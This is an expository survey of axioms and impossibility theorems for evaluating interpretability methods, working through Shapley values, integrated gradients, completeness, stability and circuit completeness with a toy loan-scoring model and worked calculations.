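# Axioms and impossibility theorems for evaluating interpretability methods

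## What is being asked of an explanation, and what can an axiom settle?

Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, develops methods for finding out why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Some methods give each input feature a number for its share in an output. Others give reasons ("the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was low") or describe the computation inside a neural network. People want an explanation to match the model, account for the whole output, be short enough to read, and not change for trivial reasons. Whether one explanation can do all of this is partly a mathematical question. To study it, researchers state each demand as an axiom, a precise property that must hold in every case, and prove which axioms can hold together.

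The use of axioms was motivated partly by frustration with experiments. A common test scrambles the pixels that a method marks as important and measures how far the model's score drops. But the score may drop only because the model was not trained on such unnatural images. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) said they turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of odd data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving explanation method. Few papers have followed their approach. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences, and found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve.

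### A loan model

A model is a function f that maps an input x to an output. Suppose a bank scores applicants on three yes-or-no features: x₁ = 1 if income is high, x₂ = 1 if debts are low, and x₃ = 1 if the applicant has a long account history. The score is

f(x) = 0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.4x₁x₂

and the bank approves anyone who scores 0.4 or more. Account history has no effect at all. The last term is an interaction, an effect of two features that is not the sum of their separate effects.

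| Income high? | Debts low? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | refuse |
| yes | no | 0.3 | refuse |
| no | yes | 0.2 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | approve |

An explainer is a procedure that takes a model, and usually an input, and returns an explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines it as a function from queries to sets of explanations, where a query consists of the feature space, the classifier and the input. This definition lets us compare what the same explainer returns for two applicants, or for two models.

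An attribution explains an output by giving each feature a number for its contribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write it as Φ(f, μ, x), where μ is the baseline, the reference for measuring contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by analogy with blame, since people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with a case in which the cause is absent. The baseline can be a single input, such as an all-black image, or a whole distribution, such as the training data. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, typically uses a single input, while SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values from game theory, uses a distribution.

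The choice of comparison changes the question an explanation answers. The approved applicant scores 0.9. The difference to explain is 0.9 if the comparison is an applicant with neither high income nor low debts, 0.6 if it is someone with high income and heavy debts, and 0.55 if it is the average of the four rows in the table, which is 0.35.

### Four common demands

*Completeness* holds when the attributions sum to the model's output minus its baseline output. With a single baseline input x′ and φⱼ for the attribution to feature j, the formula is

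φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = f(x) − f(x′).

When the baseline is a distribution, the average output over it replaces f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, for example when a model sets insurance premiums from credit features. But many different attributions can satisfy it. For the approved applicant and the all-zero baseline, (0.5, 0.4, 0), (0.7, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9) are all complete, even though the last gives all the credit to a feature that the model ignores.

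*Fidelity*, which many papers call faithfulness, is agreement between an explanation and what the model does. It has no single formula because different kinds of explanation involve different claims. If the explanation amounts to a simpler model g, a natural measure is the average squared error, E[(f(z) − g(z))²], over some set of inputs z. If the explanation is a reason, fidelity can mean that every input fitting the reason receives the same decision. For example, the attribution (0.5, 0.4, 0) can be read as the simple model g(z) = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂. It is exactly right in the first and last rows of the table and wrong by 0.2 in the two middle ones, so its average squared error is 0.02. Despite this small average error, an applicant who used g to predict what would happen if their debts rose would expect a score of 0.5 and an approval, while the model would give 0.3 and a refusal.

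*Sparsity* means that the explanation uses few features, parts or symbols. For an attribution, one can require that at most k of the φⱼ are nonzero.

*Stability* comes in two kinds. Input stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations, for instance that

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, z)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − z‖

for some fixed number L and all inputs x and z. Retraining stability means that equally good models f and f′, trained on the same data, receive the same explanation: φ(f, x) = φ(f′, x). Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, illustrate its absence with a credit model whose features include income and the ratio of debt to income. These are usually correlated, and over 20 retrainings SHAP can name income as the top factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. The lender's letter to a refused applicant would then depend on a random seed.

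### The several meanings of "completeness"

*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that the sum property, completeness, is also called "efficiency". More confusingly, "completeness" is also used for properties unrelated to sums.

Caraker and colleagues call a ranking complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. "Full ranking" is a safer name, because an attribution can be complete as a sum without giving a full ranking. For example, (0.45, 0.45, 0) adds up to 0.9 but leaves income and debts tied. Caraker and colleagues warn against this confusion in a footnote. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness as a sum and linearity (a rule for how attributions behave when a model is a sum of one-feature parts), so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved the two cannot coexist. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns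 how little users can infer from methods that satisfy both.

For explanations by reasons, completeness can mean covering every necessary fact. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022), a feature value is core to a decision if every input that receives the decision has that value, and an explanation is complete if each core value appears somewhere in it. High income and low debts are both core to approval in the loan model, so an explanation of approvals that mentioned only income would be incomplete. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, use the word differently, to mean that the explainer omits no valid explanation.

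In work on the insides of networks, a circuit is the part of a network that carries out some task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the language model GPT-2 small works out which person's name should come next in a sentence, introduced a completeness criterion based on knockouts, that is, on disabling components. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and F a measure of performance on the task. The circuit is complete if

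|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of components in C.

The criterion is needed because models can contain redundant parts. Suppose a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel, and either one alone reproduces the behaviour. An account that names only one can have perfect fidelity while omitting the other. Knocking out the named sub-circuit leaves the model's behaviour intact but leaves nothing in the account's circuit to produce it.

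*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test that others had proposed, which is to delete the circuit from the network and see whether performance collapses. This deletion test can disagree with the knockout test. If an output needs two components at once, a circuit containing only one of them passes the deletion test, because removing that component breaks the behaviour. The same circuit fails the knockout test, even when K is empty, because one component cannot do the task by itself.

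### What a demand applies to

Completeness and sparsity are properties of a single explanation. For example, anyone who has the model, the baseline and one applicant's attribution can check completeness by testing whether the attribution scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and for the baseline. Input stability and coherence are properties of an explainer across inputs. *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* states coherence as an axiom that reasons for two different decisions must never both fit the same applicant.

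Retraining stability applies to an explainer across models. Another axiom at this level is Sundararajan and colleagues' implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Examining one applicant's explanation cannot reveal a violation of either axiom. Finally, a demand can apply to the score used to evaluate explainers, for example that it must never rank a random attribution above a correct one.

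Some requirements that appear to conflict apply at different levels. Caraker and colleagues point out that fidelity concerns what one model learned, whereas retraining stability concerns what a class of models learns from the data. An auditor of a deployed loan model needs fidelity, while a scientist who wants to know which factors predict default may care more about stability. It is not obvious that a single explanation should serve both.

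*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) has separate axioms for the accuracy of each component in a description of a network and for the accuracy of the whole description. Even if every component is accurate to within a tolerance ε, the whole description may not be, because small errors can compound from one component to the next.

### Axioms and metrics

An explainer either satisfies an axiom or doesn't, whereas a metric returns a number, usually from a finite set of test cases. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 papers that proposed metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, 18 of which directly target fidelity. They also found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score.

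A metric can refute an axiom with a single counterexample, but it cannot establish one while untested cases remain. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested only a sample of a circuit's subsets K, because their number is exponential and far too large to test in full. Random subsets and subsets made up of whole functional groups of components both gave small discrepancies between circuit and model, so the circuit looked complete. A greedy search for bad cases then found subsets with discrepancies as large as 87% of the model's original performance on the task.

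Axioms have the opposite weakness, because a single violation counts as failure, however small or far-fetched, and the verdict doesn't show how large the violation is. A tolerance like the ε in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* makes this less strict, but someone has to choose its value.

A proof also cannot establish that an axiom is desirable. For example, whether a bank should give applicants numbers that add up to the score depends on what the applicants will do with them. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider fidelity necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because an explanation can be correct but too coarse to be useful.

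### Two kinds of theorem

A characterisation is a proof that exactly one explainer, or one family of explainers, satisfies a given set of axioms. Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore use an explainer from that family. The proof holds only for the setting in which it was stated. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues based their uniqueness argument for integrated gradients on a result from the economics of cost sharing. Later researchers found counterexamples, and one group attributed the problem to differences between cost sharing and machine learning.

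Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, re-established the claim with other axioms. The number of axioms they need depends on which methods they compare it with. Two axioms single out Integrated Gradients among monotone path methods, which add up the model's gradients along a path from baseline to input on which no feature reverses direction. For the wider class of all attribution methods with a baseline, one of their characterisations uses four axioms and another uses five.

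An impossibility theorem is a proof that no explainer in a stated class has all the properties on a list. Amgoud and Cooper prove theorems of both kinds from the same axioms, and the loan model is enough to follow one pair of them. Three axioms are involved:

- *Coreness*: reasons mention only feature values that are core to the decision.
- *Non-Triviality*: the explainer never returns an empty reason.
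- *Success*: every decision gets at least one reason.

Coreness and Non-Triviality together characterise the family of explainers that return only "global necessary reasons". A global necessary reason is a set of feature values shared by every input that receives the decision. High income is one such reason for approval.

Adding Success rules out every explainer, as the three refusals in the table show. One applicant has high income, another has low debts and a third has neither, so the three share no value of either feature. Account history varies freely, so no feature value is core to refusal. Coreness therefore permits only the empty reason, which Non-Triviality excludes, so a refused applicant can't be given any reason.

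### Three questions to put to a theorem

It is easy to read too much into a result like this. Three questions help with any theorem about explanations:

- Which models and explainers does it cover?
- Which definition does the work in the proof?
- Does a trivial explainer, such as a constant one, escape it?

Coverage matters because an impossibility theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that every explainer fails on at least one model in the class, but not that it fails on any particular model. If the bank approved applicants on income alone, high income would be core to approval and low income core to refusal, and an explainer could satisfy all three axioms on that model. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a fully general impossibility theorem is unobtainable for attributions, since most methods describe linear models correctly. Their own theorem assumes that the class of models is rich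 enough, and they argue that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this assumption.

The loan proof depends on the strict definition of Coreness, which requires a value to be present in every case that receives the decision, including applicants quite unlike the one who is asking. Amgoud and Cooper also study a local version, in which a reason is a part of the applicant's own data such that every change to exactly that part alters the decision. This version does give the applicant with high income and heavy debts a reason, which is the debts. With yes-or-no features, the local version always gives a reason, because the features that distinguish the applicant from someone with a different decision form one. The conflict returns only when features can take three or more values.

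Definitions of stability deserve the same suspicion. Caraker and colleagues call a ranking stable only if it is the same for all models, and they acknowledge that such a ranking trivially cannot match models whose own rankings differ.

A trivial explainer that gives every feature of every model the attribution 1/3 has perfect input stability and retraining stability. Caraker and colleagues observe that a set of axioms cannot rule out such uniform attributions unless it includes fidelity. (If the set includes completeness, the explainer must instead divide f(x) − f(x′) equally among the features, which gives the approved applicant's account history 0.3 even though it contributes nothing.) An explainer that always returns no reasons satisfies Coreness and Non-Triviality, because both axioms restrict only the reasons it returns. In their study of explanations drawn from samples of data, Amgoud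 and colleagues likewise found that an explainer returning the empty set for every question satisfies one of the five largest compatible sets of axioms.

So a proof that some axioms are compatible may be worth very little. An impossibility theorem is best assessed by finding the axiom that the constant explainer violates. This is usually some version of fidelity, and the theorem's significance then depends on how strictly fidelity is defined.

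## Which attribution axioms can hold together, and do they pick out one method?

The best-known attribution axioms come from economics, where they govern how people should split a cost or payoff they produced together. Lloyd Shapley solved the problem in 1953 for participants who either join a group or stay out. Work by Robert Aumann and Shapley in 1974 led to a rule for participants who can demand any amount. If we replace the participants with features and the cost with the model's output, these rules become Shapley-value attribution and integrated gradients, respectively. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, treats the two as separate traditions whose axioms overlap. Both methods satisfy the shared axioms, so those axioms are compatible but do not pick out one method. Some of the extra axioms that would pick out one method conflict with each other.

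### The axioms

Fix an input x and a baseline x′, and let φᵢ(f) be the attribution to feature i.

- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- *Dummy*: if changing feature i never changes f, then φᵢ(f) = 0.
- *Linearity*: φᵢ(af + bg) = aφᵢ(f) + bφᵢ(g) for all models f and g and numbers a and b.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping features i and j never changes f, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, then φᵢ(f) = φⱼ(f).
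- *Implementation invariance*: the attributions depend only on the function f, whatever network computes it.
- *Demand monotonicity*: if f never falls as feature i rises, then raising xᵢ alone never lowers φᵢ(f).

Some popular methods violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, give the example of Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley's rule one network layer at a time. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature at 1 and a zero baseline, Deep SHAP returns (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first.

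Small changes of wording can make the list inconsistent. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give three short proofs of this:

- Suppose completeness required the attributions to sum to f(x), with no baseline subtracted. A model that always outputs 5 would need attributions that sum to 5, while dummy makes every one of them zero.
- Suppose symmetry also covered features with different values. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 0) with a zero baseline, it would demand equal attributions, while completeness, dummy and linearity give (1, 0).
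- Suppose dummy covered any feature that has no effect *near* the input. A model that is flat except for one step would then get zero attributions everywhere away from the step, even when the step lies between the baseline and the input and completeness demands that something account for it.

### Shapley's formula

Let v(S) be the payoff when only the features in a set S are present. One way to define it is to give the features in S their input values and all the others their baseline values, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. The Shapley value lets the n features arrive one at a time, credits each with the change in v that it causes, and averages over all possible orders:

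φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that exclude i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity for every v.

The uniqueness proof starts by writing any v (with v(∅) set to zero) as a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, each with value 1 if all members of some set T are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T get 0 by dummy, members of T get equal shares by symmetry, and each share is 1/|T| by completeness. By linearity, the attribution for v is the same weighted sum of the attributions for these games. The loan model, with a zero baseline and the approved applicant, is 0.3 times a game for income alone, 0.2 times a game for debts alone and 0.4 times a game for the pair. Income and debts split the 0.4 equally, so income gets 0.3 + 0.2, debts get 0.2 + 0.2, and the attribution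 is (0.5, 0.4, 0).

Without linearity, the other three axioms don't pick out one method. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a rule that gives dummy features nothing and splits the rest equally. For the loan applicant it returns (0.45, 0.45, 0), which satisfies those three axioms but ignores that income matters more. So some axiom has to make the attributions depend on the model's structure. Linearity does this, but it is a strong assumption, and Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

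### The integrated gradients formula

Integrated gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from baseline to input, and adds up the effect of each along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, by which these effects sum to the total change in f. Dummy holds because f has zero derivative with respect to any feature it doesn't depend on, and linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear.

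Sundararajan and Najmi explain how close the two formulas are by treating the baseline and the input as opposite corners of a box. Shapley's rule follows the edges of the box, changing one feature completely before changing the next, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. If we cut each feature into many small steps and apply Shapley's rule to the steps, the result approaches integrated gradients for any smooth f.

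### One function, two answers

Let f = x₁x₂², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), so there is a total of 1 to share out. On the diagonal both features equal t, which gives

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3.

For the Baseline Shapley value, v is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The feature added second gets all the credit, and each feature is added second in half the orders, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2).

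Both methods satisfy the first five axioms on the list. Symmetry does not distinguish between them here, because swapping x₁ and x₂ changes this function. Their average, which gives (5/12, 7/12), also satisfies the five axioms, as does any other mixture of the two.

The two methods differ because integrated gradients uses the function's values inside the box and Baseline Shapley uses only the corners. This matters for yes-or-no features. If x₂ can only be 0 or 1, then x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ agree for every possible applicant, yet integrated gradients splits the credit 1/3 to 2/3 for the first and equally for the second. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer integrated gradients for functions of this kind. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both features at 2, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, and they call Shapley's equal split naive. A defender of Shapley could reply that the product is zero if either factor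 is missing.

### How the uniqueness claims were corrected

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods, which accumulate gradients along some route from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They added that integrated gradients is the only symmetric one among them. (They knew that Shapley's rule, which averages over many paths, also qualifies, and set it aside as too expensive to compute.)

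They took the first claim from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed that this theorem assumes costs that never fall as demand rises, and cost shares that are never negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, whose outputs can go down as well as up. Without these assumptions, paths that double back are also allowed. In the loan model, one such path raises income, improves debts, brings income back down, worsens debts again, and then raises income and improves debts once more, in that order. Adding up the changes gives income an attribution of −0.1 and debts an attribution of 1.0. The total is 0.9, as completeness requires, and all four axioms hold, but high income gets a negative attribution in a model where it can only help.

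Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding a fifth axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving from the baseline towards the input can never lower the output. The methods that satisfy all five axioms are averages of monotone path methods. To prove this for smooth models, they add a steep linear function to the model so that it never decreases, apply Friedman's theorem, and use linearity to remove the added function's contribution. They left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of path methods, monotone or not.

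This characterises a large family of methods. In the loan model, income can receive any attribution from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on which paths get the most weight. Adding symmetry fixes the attribution at 0.5, because it requires an equal split of the interaction x₁x₂. For x₁x₂², however, symmetry still allows x₁ any share from 1/3 (integrated gradients) to 1/2 (Shapley).

The claim that symmetry singles out the straight path is also false. Symmetry only constrains features whose values match, so a method can use the straight path in those cases and a different path otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by adding *affine scale invariance*, which requires that changing a feature's units or zero point leave its attribution unchanged. Any problem in which every feature differs from its baseline can then be rescaled so that all features run from 0 to 1, where symmetry requires the straight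 path. However, the result compares integrated gradients only with other methods that use a single monotone path, which excludes Shapley.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who invented SHAP, claimed that their version of Shapley's theorem did not need the symmetry axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this with a rule that adds features in a fixed order. For x₁x₂x₃, the rule gives all the credit to the last feature added, yet it satisfies all three axioms that Lundberg and Lee kept. A thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), proves uniqueness when a symmetry axiom is restored.

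### Two axioms that cannot both hold

Adding *proportionality*, another axiom from cost sharing, would single out integrated gradients. It requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi take f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients returns 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Baseline Shapley returns 170 and 46. If the features were the balances of two savings accounts and the model used only their total, a five-to-one split would seem right.

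Demand monotonicity points the other way. Let f be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a zero baseline. At (0.9, 1), integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 0.9. At (5, 1) it gives x₁ nothing, because x₂ is now the smaller throughout the path. Raising x₁ has destroyed its credit, although doing so never lowers the output. Baseline Shapley gives x₁ 0.45 and then 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for the second case, but their formula gives 0.5 to each feature.)

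No method can satisfy both demand monotonicity and proportionality if it also satisfies some basic axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality, and the example above shows that it violates demand monotonicity. In economics, *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) had already proved a stronger result, which needs no assumption about scale. It showed that no additive method that satisfies dummy can also satisfy both demand monotonicity and the cost-sharing form of proportionality.

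The choice between these properties depends on what the application needs. Proportionality makes sense when the features are amounts of the same thing, like dollars in two accounts. It is of little use when one feature is an income and another is an age, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. They conclude that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

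### What happens when a feature is absent

Shapley's theorem starts from a payoff v(S) for every set of features, but a trained model needs all its inputs at once. Someone has to decide what the output should be when only the features in S are "present". There are three common choices:

- *Single baseline*: absent features take fixed reference values.
- *Random baseline*: absent features take values drawn from the data, regardless of the features in S. Kumar and colleagues call this interventional.
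- *Conditional*: v(S) is the average output over people in the data who share the applicant's values for the features in S.

Suppose that in the bank's data income and debts are independent, each favourable half the time, and that people with high incomes always have a long account history while nobody else does. The approved applicant, who has all three favourable features, then gets these Shapley values:

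| Choice of v | Income | Debts | Account history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (all zero) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Random baseline | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Conditional | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

Every row satisfies Shapley's four axioms for its own v, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't help choose between rows. The conditional row credits account history, which the model ignores, because history carries information about income. It therefore violates the dummy axiom with respect to the model f, even though it satisfies the axiom with respect to v. Sundararajan and Najmi observed this in a linear model of diabetes progression fitted to data on 442 patients. Seven of the model's ten features had no effect on its output, but the conditional method gave them nonzero attributions.

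They also report a failure of linearity, but their example explains each part of a sum using only the features in that part. If the sum and its parts are all explained using the same set of features, conditional averages are linear in the model, and so are the attributions.

In the conditional version, a redundant feature can also change the other features' attributions, as Kumar and colleagues show. If the bank deletes the account history column, the model's outputs stay the same, but the attribution to income rises from 0.14 to 0.30 and the attribution to debts drops from 0.27 to 0.25, so income replaces debts as the more important of the two. Sundararajan and Najmi point out another problem, which arises with sparse data. If each of an applicant's values occurs nowhere else in the data, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that applicant. The first feature added then gets all the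 credit, and because each feature comes first equally often, they all receive the same attribution whatever the model does.

Random baselines avoid these problems, but they require running the model on impossible applicants, such as ones with high incomes and short account histories. The training data included no one like this, so the model's output for them may mean little. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others that exploited this by building models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP's sampling creates.

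Which failure is worse depends on the question. An auditor who suspects that a bank uses postcode as a proxy for race may welcome a method that credits correlated features, while an engineer who wants to know which inputs the code reads will not. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which satisfies the dummy axiom and lets the user choose the baseline. For example, a refused applicant could be given a baseline that matches them on features they can't change, such as age, so that the explanation credits only features they can change. But none of the listed axioms determines which baseline to choose.

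### Do the axioms suit the uses people make of them?

Even when v is fixed, several critics doubt that fairness between players is a good model of importance. Kumar and colleagues consider a model f that multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. Averaging over any absent feature makes the product zero, so v is zero unless every feature is present, and each feature gets an attribution of f(x)/d regardless of its value. Equal attributions are reasonable if the question is which features were needed, but they don't help someone decide which feature to change.

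Another of their examples concerns people who want a better outcome. Let f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person at x = 1 scores 2, the average score is 0, and the single feature gets an attribution of +2. It would be natural to conclude that a higher x would help, but x = 1 is already the peak and any change lowers the score. (A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues extends this kind of worry to complete and linear methods in general.)

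*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) makes a similar complaint about choosing which features to keep in a model, using toy examples in which the axioms hinder that choice. The loan data can illustrate the problem. Let v(S) be the share of the variation in scores that the features in S predict. Income alone predicts 56% and debts alone 36%, so someone who could keep only one feature should keep income. But the Shapley values are 41% for debts and 29% each for income and account history, because history is an exact copy of income and the two split the credit. Someone who chose the feature with the highest Shapley value would therefore keep debts.

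*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) gives a scientific version of the problem. A researcher who suspects that some mechanism causes a disease will measure many proteins related to that mechanism. The related proteins then dilute each other's scores, so each one looks less important as more are measured. Verdinelli and Wasserman question the axioms more directly in *Feature Importance* (2023). They see no reason why importance should depend on every possible submodel, or be additive when features interact. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a logical objection by exhibiting functions for which features irrelevant to a prediction receive nonzero Shapley values.

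These criticisms are consistent with Shapley's theorem. The critics accept that the formula follows from the axioms, but argue that the axioms are about how to divide a total, which is not what users wanted to know.

### Dropping an axiom

One reply is to keep the framework and give up whichever axiom causes the conflict. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, drop symmetry and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If high income causes a long account history, three of the six orders remain, and weighting them equally changes the conditional row of the table to 0.28 for income, 0.27 for debts and 0 for history. Kumar and colleagues write that the remaining features would get the same values as if the redundant feature were absent. Here those values would be 0.30 for income and 0.25 for debts, and getting them requires extra weight on the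 order that starts with debts.

This fix requires causal knowledge, and mistakes in that knowledge can badly distort the attributions. If the analyst had the causal direction backwards, history would get 0.28 and income would get nothing, even though the model never uses history. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

A method can give up completeness instead. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) studies "probabilistic values", which average a feature's marginal contributions with weights other than Shapley's. They all satisfy linearity and dummy, but generally not completeness or symmetry. A simple one removes a feature from the full set and measures how much the value drops. In the feature selection example, this does not help income, because removing either copy causes no drop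 while the other remains. Income and history both score zero.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) attributes the information lost in attributions to linearity. With three features, v consists of seven numbers (excluding the empty set), and a linear rule reduces them to three, so very different games must share the same attributions. The paper proves that, for three or more features, any game can be altered so that its Shapley values stay the same but the order of adding features that builds up the payoff fastest changes. This is a serious loss for anyone who uses attributions to rank features. However, the loss comes from reducing seven numbers to three, and a nonlinear rule that also returns three numbers can only change which information is lost.

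### Rebuilding attribution from simple pieces

Taimeskhanov and Garreau go further and discard completeness, dummy and symmetry. They argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive, because any method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity, along with a continuity condition, must stay close to a crude method that multiplies each feature's gradient by that feature's change from the baseline. But the axioms restrict methods less than this suggests, because the bound on the difference grows with the model's curvature and so allows large disagreements on models with strong interactions.

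Their alternative starts from the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The user decides what attribution each feature should get for each box. Sums of boxes can approximate any continuous model, so linearity and continuity then extend the user's decision to all such models. Continuity here means that if a sequence of models approaches f, with the largest gap between outputs shrinking to zero, their attributions approach those of f. Under these two conditions every attribution has the form

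φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ,ₓ(y),

where μⱼ,ₓ is a measure, a way of weighting regions of the input space (the weights may be negative). Choosing an attribution method amounts to choosing these measures.

In the framework's main example, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature is held at its input value and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For f = x₁x₂² at (1, 1), this gives (1/3, 1/2), which sums to 5/6. In the loan model, treated as a function of numbers between 0 and 1, account history receives 0.35, the average score, even though the model ignores it. Subtracting the average output from every attribution would reduce this to zero. The framework allows that subtraction but does not require it, so a user who wants ignored features to score zero, as the dummy axiom requires, has to add that condition separately.

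The continuity condition is also stronger than it looks, because it excludes integrated gradients. The function sin(n(x₁ − x₂))/n shrinks towards zero everywhere as n grows, but its gradient at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays at (1, −1). Integrated gradients along that line therefore gives the function the attribution (1, −1) for every n, while a model that is always zero gets (0, 0). Baseline Shapley satisfies the condition because it uses only the model's outputs at a fixed set of points. For the same reason, the bound that Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove against the older axioms covers Baseline Shapley but not integrated gradients, the method for which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced those axioms.

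## What can a user learn from attributions that add up to the output?

A refused applicant who reads an attribution probably wants to know whether earning a little more would help. A hospital may want to know whether its model's output depends on a label printed on the X-ray as well as on the lung. Both questions are about how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if a method satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, no rule for answering such questions from its attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

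### The question as a hypothesis test

Suppose the user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near an input x, such as "would earning up to 5,000 more raise this applicant's score?" The question divides the possible models into those where the answer is yes and those where it is no. The user answers it by applying a rule to the attribution, such as "answer yes if the attribution to income is positive". Any rule is allowed, including one that involves chance.

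Bilodeau and colleagues grade a rule by two numbers:

- *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability that the rule answers yes, over all models for which yes is correct.
- *Specificity* is the lowest probability that the rule answers no, over all models for which no is correct.

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers yes with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, so random guessing always gives a total of 1. (The paper attaches the names "type I error" and "type II error" to the two kinds of mistake the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect the result.)

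Two tasks recur in the paper. In recourse, the user wants to know which way to move a feature to get a better outcome. In spurious feature detection, the user wants to know whether a feature has any effect on the output near x.

### The case of one feature

With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution entirely. It has to be

φ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X is drawn from the baseline. The formula uses the model's output at x and its average output over the baseline. It does not use the slope at x or anything else about how the output changes nearby.

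Suppose a bank scores people on income alone, and the applicant earns 50,000. In the baseline, half the people earn 30,000 and half earn 70,000. Here are three possible models, each of which follows a straight line between the incomes shown:

| Model near 50,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 | 55,000 | 70,000 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
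| Falling | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Flat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The baseline average is 0.3 in every row, so the attribution is always 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A small raise would help the applicant under the first model, hurt them under the second and do nothing under the third. The applicant can't tell from the attribution which effect a small raise would have.

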